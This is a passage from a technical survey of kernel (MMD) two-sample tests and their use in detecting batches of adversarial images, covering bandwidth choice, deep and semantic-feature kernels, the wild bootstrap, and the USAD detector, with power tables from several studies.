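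In their Gaussian experiment, Reddi and colleagues used the fair shift and tried bandwidths from 1 up to d. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The best bandwidth was about √d, which is also what the median heuristic selects, a popular rule that uses the median distance between pairs of points. Power fell in the same way when the two Gaussians differed in the variance of one coordinate instead of in their means.

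They also derived the true value. For Gaussians with variance 1 in each coordinate, and a shift of length 1, it is approximately

MMD² ≈ 1 / (γ² (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

This is largest when the bandwidth γ equals √d, where it is close to 1/(2.7d). In 100 dimensions with a bandwidth of 1, it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵.

The table gives a rough calculation of how this affects the test at the best bandwidth, with 100 observations in each sample. The third column is the standard deviation of the estimate when the two distributions are equal.

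| Dimensions | True MMD² | Chance fluctuation | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0032 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 | 30% |

The estimate actually gets more precise as dimensions are added, but the quantity it estimates shrinks faster.

Other tests share this weakness. In the table, the ratio of the true value to its fluctuation is about n/(2.8√d), so the MMD test needs a few times √d observations. The number needed grows at the same rate for the Gaussian mean test in the previous section, and no test that has to look for a shift in any direction can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Someone who knew that only the first coordinate could change would do much better by testing it alone. With 100 observations in each sample, the difference between the two averages of that coordinate is 1, give or take 0.14, in any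 number of dimensions.

It is less clear whether constant divergence is the right model for adversarial images. A cap on the change to each pixel value still lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which resembles the shift (1, 1, …, 1) that is easier to detect. But the direction of the change differs from image to image, so the average image may barely change.

### Bandwidth and fine detail

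A wide bandwidth works well in the Gaussian example because a shift of the whole distribution is a coarse difference. Detecting fine differences requires a narrow bandwidth. Suppose two densities differ by a ripple, with crests and troughs at regular intervals over a wide range. The kernel averages over a neighbourhood about as wide as its bandwidth, so if several crests and troughs fit inside, they cancel. For a Gaussian kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of ten bandwidths has 82% of the weight in MMD² that a ripple with a very long wavelength would have. If the wavelength is one bandwidth, the figure falls to about three billionths, even though the total variation distance between the densities can be the same in both cases.

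The median heuristic does not account for this. Sutherland and colleagues note that it often works well, but fails when the scale on which the two distributions differ is not the scale on which the data as a whole vary. It is also not always the best choice for coarse differences. When Reddi and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with Laplace distributions and used a matching kernel, bandwidths well above the median gave more power.

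*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) describes the problem for kernels in general by writing MMD² as a weighted sum of the squared components of the difference between the distributions, ordered roughly from coarse to fine. For any bounded kernel, the weights shrink towards 0 for the finer components. A difference that lies mostly in those components therefore contributes very little to MMD², and detecting it takes far more data than it should.

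With a fixed kernel, the MMD test is in one sense already as good as possible. Kim and Schrab's *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023, revised 2026) studies MMD tests that add random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and its results also cover the case where the noise is negligible. In that case, with n observations in each sample, the test reliably detects any difference whose MMD is above a constant multiple of 1/√n, a rate that doesn't include the number of dimensions. No test can reliably detect every difference with a much smaller MMD.

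However, this result uses the MMD itself to measure the difference. In the table above, the MMD shrank with dimension even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence stayed the same, and in the ripple example it fell almost to zero even though the total variation distance stayed the same. For differences measured by the L2 distance between the densities, the MMD test with a fixed kernel does not achieve the best possible rate.

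One remedy is to shrink the bandwidth as data accumulate. Earlier researchers had shown that this reaches the best rate for smooth differences, and Hagrass and Sriperumbudur explain why. For N observations in d dimensions and a difference of smoothness β, the bandwidth should be about N^(−2/(4β + d)). The smallest squared L2 distance the test can detect then shrinks like N^(−4β/(4β + d)), which is the testing rate from the previous section in another form. In that section's example, with β = 2, d = 10 and about 32,000 samples, the formula gives a bandwidth of 0.32, which is also the side of the boxes in the box-counting test. An MMD test with the right bandwidth resembles box counting with soft edges, because it compares how often points fall close together within each sample and across the two samples.

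The other remedy, spectral regularisation, keeps the kernel and changes the weights. It replaces each weight w with w/(w + λ), where λ is a small number. If three components have weights 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001, the second counts for a hundredth as much as the first. With λ = 0.0001, the new weights are 0.999, 0.91 and 0.01. The first two now count almost equally, and the third, which would mostly add noise, still counts for little.

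Hagrass and Sriperumbudur prove that both remedies meet the same condition. Roughly, λ has to be below the kernel's original weight on every frequency at which the distributions could differ. Narrowing the kernel spreads its weight over higher frequencies, and lowering λ relaxes the requirement. Lowering λ works for kernels whose weights fall off gradually, such as the Laplace kernel. The weights of a Gaussian kernel fall so fast that λ would have to be too small to use with components estimated from data, so in their analysis the Gaussian kernel has to be narrowed even with regularisation. Regularisation also requires part of the data to estimate the components, which depend on the unknown distributions, and the best rate then holds only for sufficiently smooth differences.

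Nobody knows β in advance, so the right bandwidth is also unknown. A common solution is to run the test at many bandwidths and make each threshold stricter, so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. With ten bandwidths, each test could use a level of 0.5%. In theory this makes the test only slightly less sensitive, since the smallest difference it can detect is multiplied by a power of log log N.

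Another approach is to drop the fine components. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) keeps only a small number of leading components, because estimates of the rest are so noisy that including them can severely reduce power. The resulting test has almost no power against differences in the components it drops, but the ordinary MMD test also detects those differences poorly, because the noise from all those components obscures the signal.

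Neither remedy can reduce the figure of 10^770 samples that the previous section gave for CIFAR-10 images. A test on images therefore has to focus on the differences that are likely to occur, as the single-coordinate test did in the Gaussian example.

### Choosing the kernel that gives the most power

One can learn the kernel from examples of the two distributions instead of fixing it in advance. This requires a score for how good a kernel is. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD values are not comparable across kernels, so the size of the MMD can't serve as this score. For example, multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 but doesn't change the outcome of any permutation test.

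Sutherland and colleagues score a kernel by the power of its test. When the distributions differ and both samples have n observations, the estimate of MMD² approximately follows a bell curve around the true value, with standard deviation σ/√n. The power is therefore approximately

Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate. The first term grows like √n and the second shrinks like 1/√n, so for large samples the kernel with the highest ratio MMD²/σ gives the most powerful test. Rescaling the kernel changes both parts of the ratio equally, so it no longer affects the choice. For small samples the threshold term also matters, and the kernel with the highest ratio may not give the most powerful test.

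A Gaussian kernel's only adjustable parameter is its bandwidth. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, show why adjusting it may not be enough. In one of their synthetic problems, both distributions have nine clusters in the same places, but the clusters are round in one distribution and each stretched differently in the other. A Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way at every location and in every direction, so no single bandwidth suits all nine clusters.

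They replace it with a deep kernel, which first passes both inputs through a neural network φ and then compares the outputs:

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + c] · q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel applied to the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel applied to the raw inputs, and c is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q stops the whole kernel from treating very distant inputs as alike. Together with c, it also keeps the whole kernel characteristic, even if training goes badly and the network maps different inputs to the same output. Training adjusts the network, the bandwidths and c to raise the estimated ratio MMD²/σ.

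Liu and colleagues compared real handwritten digits with digits from a generative model. With 400 images in each sample, the deep kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, while a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth detected it 36% of the time. On a four-dimensional physics problem with 3,000 observations in each sample, the deep kernel detected the difference 40% of the time and the Gaussian kernel 38%. A flexible kernel helps when the difference has a complicated structure, as it often does in images.

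The training objective also affected the test's power. On the same digits, training a deep kernel to maximise the MMD instead of the ratio gave a power of 76%, and training its network as a classifier to label each image as real or generated gave 80%. Liu and colleagues prove that testing whether a classifier can tell two samples apart better than chance is equivalent to an MMD test with a very crude kernel. That kernel records only which side of the decision boundary each input falls on, so it discards information about how confident the classifier was.

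### Why the data must be split

Suppose two distributions are equal, and a statistician tries 20 kernels on the same data and reports the one with the smallest p-value. If the 20 tests were independent, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, at least one would reject equality 64% of the time. Training a network amounts to trying an enormous number of kernels. It will find one that separates the two samples by their accidental differences, and shuffling the labels afterwards won't reveal this, because the kernel fits the actual split better than any shuffled one.

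Training a new kernel for every shuffle would be valid, since the kernel would then have the same chance of fitting accidental differences in each split. But with 200 shuffles plus the original split, that means training 201 networks. The usual solution is to train the kernel on one part of the data and run the whole permutation test on the rest. The kernel then does not depend on the test points, so when the two distributions are equal, the test points' labels remain interchangeable and the false-alarm guarantee holds.

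Choi and Kim call the resulting loss of power the main criticism of this approach, because the training points no longer contribute to the test. Liu and colleagues showed that, in theory, the number of training points should grow roughly like N^(3/4), so with very large samples most of the data should go to the test. They also proved that the estimated ratio approaches the true one as the training set grows, so training eventually finds the best kernel available. However, the error bound grows with the number of parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters and 1,000 training points, the bound's main term is about 80 with constants left out, while a ratio of 1 would already make the test powerful. At that size the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and the evidence for deep kernels comes from experiments.

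*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) lists three ways to avoid splitting the data: learning the kernel from auxiliary data, correcting the p-value for the selection, and combining tests over a fixed collection of kernels with thresholds set jointly. The last keeps all the data for the test, but someone has to pick a good collection in advance. *DUAL* (2025) splits the data and uses the training part to learn several different kernels at once, so the test does not depend on a single guess about where the difference lies.

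A defender has more to work with than a statistician who knows nothing about the two samples. Someone who already has examples of an attack can train the kernel on those and on clean images before any queries arrive, then use every query in the batch for the test. The kernel can also compare features taken from the classifier under attack. Sutherland and colleagues derived their criterion for samples of equal size, but the batch will usually be much smaller than the clean reference set. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the criterion to any fixed ratio of sizes. The kernel is still chosen to maximise MMD² divided by σ, but σ now depends on the ratio, so the best kernel for 100 queries against 100 clean images may not be the best for 100 against 10,000.

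## Why the test first failed on adversarial images and what made it work

In 2017, one group reported that MMD could detect adversarial examples, and another reported that it could not. In 2020, a third group traced the failure to the way the earlier groups had used the test.

### A success with large perturbations

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. The same reasoning applies to ordinary errors. A classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels one clean image in 20, and a batch of only those images would also differ from the clean data, although nobody tampered with them. The argument also doesn't show that the difference is large enough to detect.

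They therefore checked by experiment, using MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. They resampled the data 10,000 times to set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. For each attack and batch size, they ran the test on 200 random batches and counted the attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected all 200. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as they should.

The data came from three sources: MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits; Android apps, each described by 955 yes-or-no features; and blood samples from cancer patients and healthy people, with five measurements each. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, a saliency-map attack that changes a few well-chosen features, and two attacks designed for support vector machines and decision trees. The table gives the smallest batch that led to confident detection.

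| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency map | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not run |
| Decision tree | not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

Running the test separately for each class lowered some of these numbers further.

However, the perturbations were large. On the digits, the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by 0.275 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, or about 70/255, which is almost nine times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The attack that escaped detection changed one pixel per digit on average. The digits it altered had an MMD of 0.10 from the training data, about the same as untouched test digits, compared with 0.60 for the fast gradient sign method. According to a footnote in the paper, attacks based on optimisation can defeat the approach.

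### A failure with small ones

That concession refers to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Most of the detectors required an attack designed around them, but a general-purpose attack defeated the MMD test, even though the attacker did not know that the test existed.

Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class t. For a clean image x, it searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

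‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the score that the network gives to class i before it converts scores into probabilities. The inner maximum runs over all classes except t, so the difference measures how far the score for t is below the highest of the others. Once the score for t leads by κ, the second term stops falling, and only a smaller change to the image can lower the total. A binary search finds a suitable weight c.

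The fast gradient sign method, by contrast, moves every pixel by the full budget, even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, a step of 0.275 produces a change with a Euclidean length of up to 7.7, while Carlini and Wagner's changes had an average length of 2.05. On CIFAR-10 their average was 0.169, about a tenth of the length that a step of 8/255 on every value would give.

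Against this attack, the MMD test found no significant difference with 100 digits. On CIFAR-10 it found none even with 10,000 images, the entire test set.

The definition of MMD helps explain why. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth γ, a permitted function can change by at most δ/γ between two images that are δ apart. An attack moves each clean image in a batch by a distance δ, so the average of any permitted function changes by at most δ/γ, and the MMD cannot exceed that. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, and the median heuristic would set γ to about the same value. The MMD is then at most 0.169/20, or about 0.008, which makes MMD² at most about 0.00007. In the Gaussian examples of the previous section, chance alone moved the estimate by 0.0003 to 0.003 with 100 observations.

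With 10,000 images, chance fluctuations would be about 100 times smaller, so this ceiling cannot fully explain the second failure. But a batch reaches the ceiling only if every perturbation pushes the function in the same direction. An attack that tailors each perturbation to its image probably pushes in many directions, so most of the effect cancels.

MNIST may also have made detection look easier than it is. While examining a different detector, Carlini and Wagner noticed that pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly black, and that typical attacks turn some of them slightly grey. These grey pixels make the attack easier to detect, but the black border comes from how MNIST's creators centred the digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs don't have one.

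Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification", since even MMD, one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, had failed. They tested one statistic with one kernel on raw pixels, so their result did not show whether the two distributions were nearly the same or the kernel was a poor choice.

### Three faults in the earlier use

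Gao and colleagues took up that question. They first reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10, using six attacks and a Gaussian kernel on pixels. They then named three faults in how earlier researchers had used the test:

- The Gaussian kernel treats all pixel differences alike, so it measures the similarity of images poorly.
- Nobody had tuned its bandwidth for test power.
- The permutation threshold assumes independent data, but adversarial examples may depend on one another.

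The first two faults reduce power, while the third can raise the false-alarm rate.

They had in mind a company that hires people to label training images and may want to check whether a competitor has persuaded some of the labellers to slip in adversarial examples. In that setting, batches of several hundred images are normal and the answer isn't needed immediately.

### A kernel on semantic features

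To address the first fault, Gao and colleagues compare images mainly by their semantic features:

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + c] · q(x, y)

This is the deep kernel from the previous section, except that φ(x) is now the output of the second-to-last layer of a classifier already trained to label clean images. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, this output is 512 numbers. The classifier stays fixed, so the test only has to learn c and the bandwidths of the Gaussian kernels κ and q, whereas the earlier kernel had to learn a whole network from a few hundred images.

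Semantic features help because the classifier's last layer computes the class scores directly from these 512 numbers, so an attack cannot change an image's class without changing them. A perturbation of 8/255 moves a photograph by at most 1.7 in pixel space, where two photographs are typically 20 apart, but in feature space it has to move the image across the boundary between two classes. Gao and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found that clean images form a separate cluster for each class, while the clusters largely disappear for adversarial images. They also compared five layers of ResNet-18 and found larger discrepancies in the late layers than in the early ones.

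But an attack only has to move the features across the boundary. They could land in the middle of the wrong class's cluster, where they would look like the features of a clean image. Standard attacks do not aim for that, and the test relies on the differences they leave between adversarial and clean features.

To fix the second fault, Gao and colleagues choose c and the bandwidths to maximise the estimated ratio MMD²/σ, the power criterion from the previous section. If the queries depend on one another, σ changes by a factor that varies with the kernel. They prove that this factor is bounded but leave it out, so the criterion is only approximate for dependent data.

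The training uses part of the suspicious data. In the experiments, training used 500 clean and 500 suspicious images, and the test then ran on other images. To test 500 queries, a defender therefore needs about 1,000 in total, unless they already have examples of the same attack.

### Dependent images and the wild bootstrap

The third fault is easiest to see in a test that compares average brightness. If a batch of 500 images consists of four slightly different versions of each original, it contains only 125 originals. Its average therefore varies by chance about as much as the average of 125 independent images, or twice as much as the average of 500. The permutation test scatters the four versions across both groups when it reshuffles the data, so it sets the threshold as if all 500 images were independent. If two such batches come from the same source, a test with a nominal false-alarm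 rate of 5% reports a difference about 33% of the time.

The wild bootstrap avoids reshuffling. It leaves every image in its place and gives it a random weight, then recomputes the estimate with each similarity multiplied by the weights of its two images. Gao and colleagues generate the weights one after another:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · z_t

where z_t is fresh Gaussian noise. They then subtract the average weight within each sample, so that the weights add up to zero. Any overall difference between the two samples therefore cancels, and only chance variation remains. Neighbouring weights have a correlation of e^(−1/l), so images that are next to each other receive similar weights and still vary together. The threshold is the value that 5% of the recomputed estimates exceed. In theory this works if the dependence fades with distance in the sequence, which means that related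 images have to be near each other.

Gao and colleagues tested this on two pools of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. They made one by attacking images from the classifier's training set, and the other by attacking each test image four times with Square, a black-box attack based on random search. When both samples came from the same pool, an MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel and an ordinary permutation threshold rejected more than 5% of the time. The wild bootstrap brought the rate back to about 5%.

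It is less clear that dependence was the cause. They chose l = 0.2 from eight candidates because it gave a false-alarm rate closest to 5% on clean images. At this value, neighbouring weights have a correlation of only 0.7%, so the procedure treats the images as practically independent. They also measured dependence directly, and their score was about 1% higher for attacked images than for clean ones at a budget of 6/255, and about 13% higher at 20/255. But with a fixed bandwidth and finite samples, such a score also rises when images simply become more different from one another.

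The third fault probably matters less to a defender than the other two. False alarms occur on clean queries, and if those queries are independent, the permutation threshold is valid no matter how attackers produce their images. The threshold would fail if clean queries came in related groups, such as successive frames of a video. Zhou and colleagues returned to the permutation test for their own detector in 2026.

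### Results on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues used ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 in their main experiments. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), AutoAttack, Square, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They used eight budgets, from 6/255 to 20/255, and most batches contained 500 images. After each round of training, they ran the test on 100 random batches, and they repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

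They compared their test with the original Gaussian test, the same test with a tuned bandwidth, a deep kernel trained from scratch, classifier-based tests, and two tests that compare the samples at a few chosen points or frequencies. Their test had the highest power against every attack at every budget. It also did best on photographs of house numbers and on a larger collection, Tiny-ImageNet, with false-alarm rates of 5.3% and 4.9% respectively.

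Gao and colleagues built two more tests from features that earlier detectors had used to recognise individual adversarial images. Both tests had false-alarm rates far above 5% on clean data, so their power would have meant little, and the team dropped them from the comparison.

The CIFAR-10 experiments still leave out the very small changes that had defeated the original test. Carlini and Wagner had searched for the smallest successful change, and a change of length 0.169, spread evenly over 3,072 values, is less than 1/255 per value. Gao and colleagues gave their version of that attack the same limits per value as the other attacks, starting at 6/255.

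Zhou and colleagues later ran the same test at smaller budgets as a baseline for their own detector. The table shows the test's power on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50 attacked images and ResNet-18 as both the target and the source of the features.

| Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 16% | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 15% | 25% | 79% | 98% |
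| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 15% | 14% | 48% | 95% |
| Fast gradient sign | 19% | 23% | 68% | 100% |
| PGD | 19% | 20% | 83% | 99% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the repaired test works very well, even with a tenth as many images as Gao and colleagues mostly used. At 1/255 it detects fewer than one in five attacked batches, compared with the one in 20 clean batches it would flag by mistake. Larger batches would presumably help. The exact percentages are not very stable, since Zhou and colleagues elsewhere report a power of 56% for PGD at 4/255 under what appear to be the same conditions.

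The results also depend on the network. When Zhou and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a wider network, both as the target of the attacks and as the source of the features, the test's power at 4/255 ranged from 29% for the basic iterative method to 75% for AutoAttack.

### What the trained classifier contributes

The three repairs did not contribute equally. Tuning the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel on pixels already improved the test greatly. Gao and colleagues then used the wild bootstrap with both this tuned kernel and the deep kernel, so that these two tests, like the one with semantic features, had a kernel trained for power and the same kind of threshold. The test with semantic features still had the highest power.

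The features help because the attack was designed to change what the classifier computes, so the difference is large in the features that the test compares. Having fewer dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, because even with 512 features instead of 3,072 pixel values, the formula for smooth densities still requires 10^130 samples to detect a difference of 0.1 in total variation in the hardest case.

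If this is right, the test should get weaker when the attack targets a different classifier from the one that supplies the features. Gao and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using PGD at 8/255, and reported that the test still worked well. They credit transferability, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others, but this may be stronger here because the two networks have similar architectures.

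Zhou and colleagues tried less similar networks at 4/255, with 50 images per batch. They took the features from ResNet-18 each time, but attacked ResNet-18 itself, one of two wider networks, or a transformer, which has a quite different design. Against AutoAttack, power was 99.5% when ResNet-18 was the target and 37% to 40% when one of the others was. Against PGD, it fell from 56% to between 20% and 40%. The fast gradient sign method was the exception, with power of 61% for ResNet-18 and 60% to 79% for the others. So the features are most useful to a defender who knows which classifier the attacker is targeting.

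The test's success is incomplete evidence that comparison is the easier task, because the test uses features that a classifier had already learned from labelled images. Gao and colleagues report that their test takes about 12.5 seconds to train and run, compared with 47 seconds for a deep kernel, but this excludes training the classifier, which took 150 passes through 50,000 labelled images. A defender who already has a classifier to protect can get the features without further training, both for this test and for the defence of Zhang and colleagues, which also uses them. A density model of the same 512 features would start with the same advantage, whereas a density model of raw photographs has to learn everything about them without labels.

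## Small batches, mixed batches and harmless changes in the data

The test on semantic features gives one answer for a whole batch of queries. That answer's reliability depends on the number of queries, how many are adversarial, and whether the clean ones still resemble the reference data.

### Why a batch is easier to judge than one image

In the first section's example, 30% of clean images and 90% of attacked images fall in a certain region. A detector that flags every image in this region wrongly flags 30% of clean images and misses 10% of attacked ones, so its error rates add up to 40%. This is the lowest total possible for any detector that tests one image at a time, because it equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

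With 20 images from the same source, the defender can count how many fall in the region. About 0.5% of clean batches have 12 or more images there, compared with almost all attacked batches.

Zhang and colleagues make this argument more generally. They cite a 2022 theorem that a detector examining one input at a time can be perfect only if the two kinds of input occupy separate regions, and they argue that clean and adversarial images do not.

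Rejecting a batch does not show whether any particular image in it is adversarial. Zhou and colleagues partly make up for this by splitting their own statistic, described below, into one contribution per query, so that an operator can examine the largest contributors first. The false-alarm guarantee covers only the batch, not this ranking. Zhou and colleagues also suggest passing rejected batches to a single-image detector.

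Small batches also lower the power. The MMD test's power was about 91% with 100 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

### Dilution

Those batches contained only adversarial images. In practice, an attacker's queries usually arrive among other people's.

If a share π of the batch is adversarial, the average of any function over the batch is (1 − π) times its clean average plus π times its adversarial average. This differs from the clean average by π times the gap between the adversarial and clean averages. Every function's gap shrinks by the same factor, so MMD, which is the largest gap, falls to π times its value for a fully adversarial batch, and MMD² falls to π² times. With a 20% share, MMD² is 4% of its value for a fully adversarial batch.

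The chance fluctuations in the estimate do not shrink with π. They shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images, so detecting a signal at 4% of its original strength takes about 25 times as many images in both the reference set and the batch. A test that worked with 50 adversarial images would need about 1,250 queries, 250 of them adversarial.

Zhou and colleagues measured how the power of MMD on semantic features changes when only some of the images in a batch are adversarial. For PGD at 4/255 with batches of 50, power was 83% when all the images were adversarial. It fell to 34% when 60% of them were and to 5% when 20% were, which is no better than rejecting at random.

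### A difference in spread

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a statistic with a stronger signal. They noticed that features varied much more in adversarial batches than in clean ones, while the MMD values of the two largely overlapped.

MMD with a characteristic kernel responds to differences in spread, but often weakly. Suppose two Gaussian distributions have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and the kernel has a bandwidth of 5. The true MMD² is 0.0014. With 50 observations in each sample, chance moves the estimate by about 0.0020, so the difference is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. A narrower kernel would do better, but in many dimensions the median heuristic sets a bandwidth that is wide compared with the spread in any one direction.

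The variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread directly. For a distribution P, a kernel k and semantic features φ, the spread is

V(P) = E k(φ(X), φ(X)) − E k(φ(X), φ(X′))

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between two random images. The statistic is VD = (V(P) − V(Q))². In the Gaussian example, the two values of V differ by 0.042, and chance moves the difference by only about 0.010. The difference in spread now stands out clearly.

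### Sensitivity to noise

The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how strongly the classifier's features react to noise. An attack usually stops soon after it pushes an image across a decision boundary, and Zhou and colleagues expect the features to be less stable near that boundary.

For each image x, they make K = 200 copies and add independent Gaussian noise δ to each, with a standard deviation of 1/255 per pixel value. They pass the copies through the classifier and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting features:

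Σₓ = (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (φ(x + δₖ) − φ̄)(φ(x + δₖ) − φ̄)ᵀ

Here φ̄ is the average over the copies. Large entries in the matrix mean that the features change a lot under noise. The method first compresses the features with principal component analysis to keep the matrices small. PCD is then MMD² computed on each image's covariance matrix instead of the image itself, using a kernel that compares matrices.

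In a simulation with a two-dimensional classifier, Zhou and colleagues found that VD responded to the spread of the queries and PCD to their closeness to the boundary. Widening the query distribution without moving it closer to the boundary raised VD from 0.0035 to 0.218 and left PCD at 0. Moving the queries towards the boundary while keeping the spread fixed raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 and left VD near 0.003.

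### One test from two statistics

Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD) puts the two estimates into a vector T = (VD, PCD) and computes

USAD = Tᵀ S⁻¹ T

The 2×2 matrix S describes how much VD and PCD each vary by chance and how much they vary together. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from clean data. If the two statistics were uncorrelated, the formula would reduce to VD²/s₁² + PCD²/s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations on clean data. The formula therefore gives less weight to a noisier statistic and avoids double-counting what the two statistics share.

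This weighting helps a little. Against PGD at 1/255, USAD had a power of 79.7%, compared with 75.2% for an equally weighted sum of the two statistics. In a similar experiment, adding MMD as a third component reduced the power from 76.9% to 61.1%, because MMD added noise but little signal against such a weak attack.

USAD controls false alarms with a single permutation test on the combined statistic. Running two tests at 5% each could raise the overall false-alarm rate to nearly 10%. This control holds only if S stays fixed during the shuffling and comes from data that the test does not use.

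### Results for small and mixed batches

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and each figure is an average over 1,000 repetitions. The comparison included Gao and colleagues' test on semantic features and three tests that combine several MMD kernels: MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL. The table gives the power against PGD at 4/255 when every query is adversarial.

| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
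|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on semantic features | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD accounts for most of the improvement here. The next table keeps the batch at 50 queries and reduces the adversarial share. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate.

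| Test | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on semantic features | 83% | 62% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| MMDAgg | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 91% | 68% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| MMD-DUAL | 100% | 99% | 81% | 27% | 7% | 4% |
| PCD alone | 100% | 95% | 36% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

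The figures for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE with 50 adversarial queries differ by about nine percentage points between the two experiments, so a small gap between tests means little. The gap between VD and the MMD tests at a 20% share is much larger.

Dilution affects VD too, but mixing also creates spread of its own. For a batch with adversarial share π, Zhou and colleagues derive

V(batch) − V(clean) = π · [V(adversarial) − V(clean) + (1 − π) · MMD²]

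The MMD² term appears because a mixture of two groups with different centres tends to be more spread out than either group alone. The two effects add up if adversarial images are more spread out than clean ones, and partly cancel if they are less spread out.

At a 20% share, VD alone detected the attack more than twice as often as USAD. PCD was close to chance there, so it probably added mostly noise. But VD is less dependable on other networks. When Zhou and colleagues attacked a wider network at 4/255 and took the features from it, VD detected PGD only 32% of the time, compared with 94% for PCD and 96% for USAD.

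### Results for small budgets

USAD had a power of 100% against all five attacks at a budget of 8/255, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, where the target was the larger ResNet-50. The table gives its power at smaller budgets, with 50 adversarial queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
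| AutoAttack | 30% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 22% | 99% | 100% | 20% | 63% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 53% | 85% | 100% | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign | 81% | 84% | 99% | 14% | 31% | 97% |
| PGD | 66% | 93% | 100% | 22% | 81% | 99% |

On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, MMD on semantic features detected AutoAttack 95% of the time but the other four attacks only 40% to 49%. USAD also did much better than this earlier test when the attack targeted a different classifier from the one that supplied the features. With features from ResNet-18 and the same budget, USAD detected every batch, whichever of four networks the attacker had targeted. The earlier test therefore depended on knowing the target partly because its statistic was weak.

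Some of the power at 1/255 may come from the choice of images. Zhou and colleagues run the test on images that fool the classifier, and a change this small mainly works on images that were already close to a decision boundary. A batch of these images could differ from ordinary clean data even before the attack. Comparing the attacked images with their own originals would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the selection.

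The attacks in these tables also took no account of the detector, and USAD loses some of its power against attacks that do.

### When one query in ten is adversarial

Zhou and colleagues also tested much larger batches with much lower shares of adversarial images, using PGD at 8/255 and 100 clean reference images. The table gives USAD's power.

| Adversarial share | 50 queries | 100 queries | 200 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
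|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 84% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 11% |

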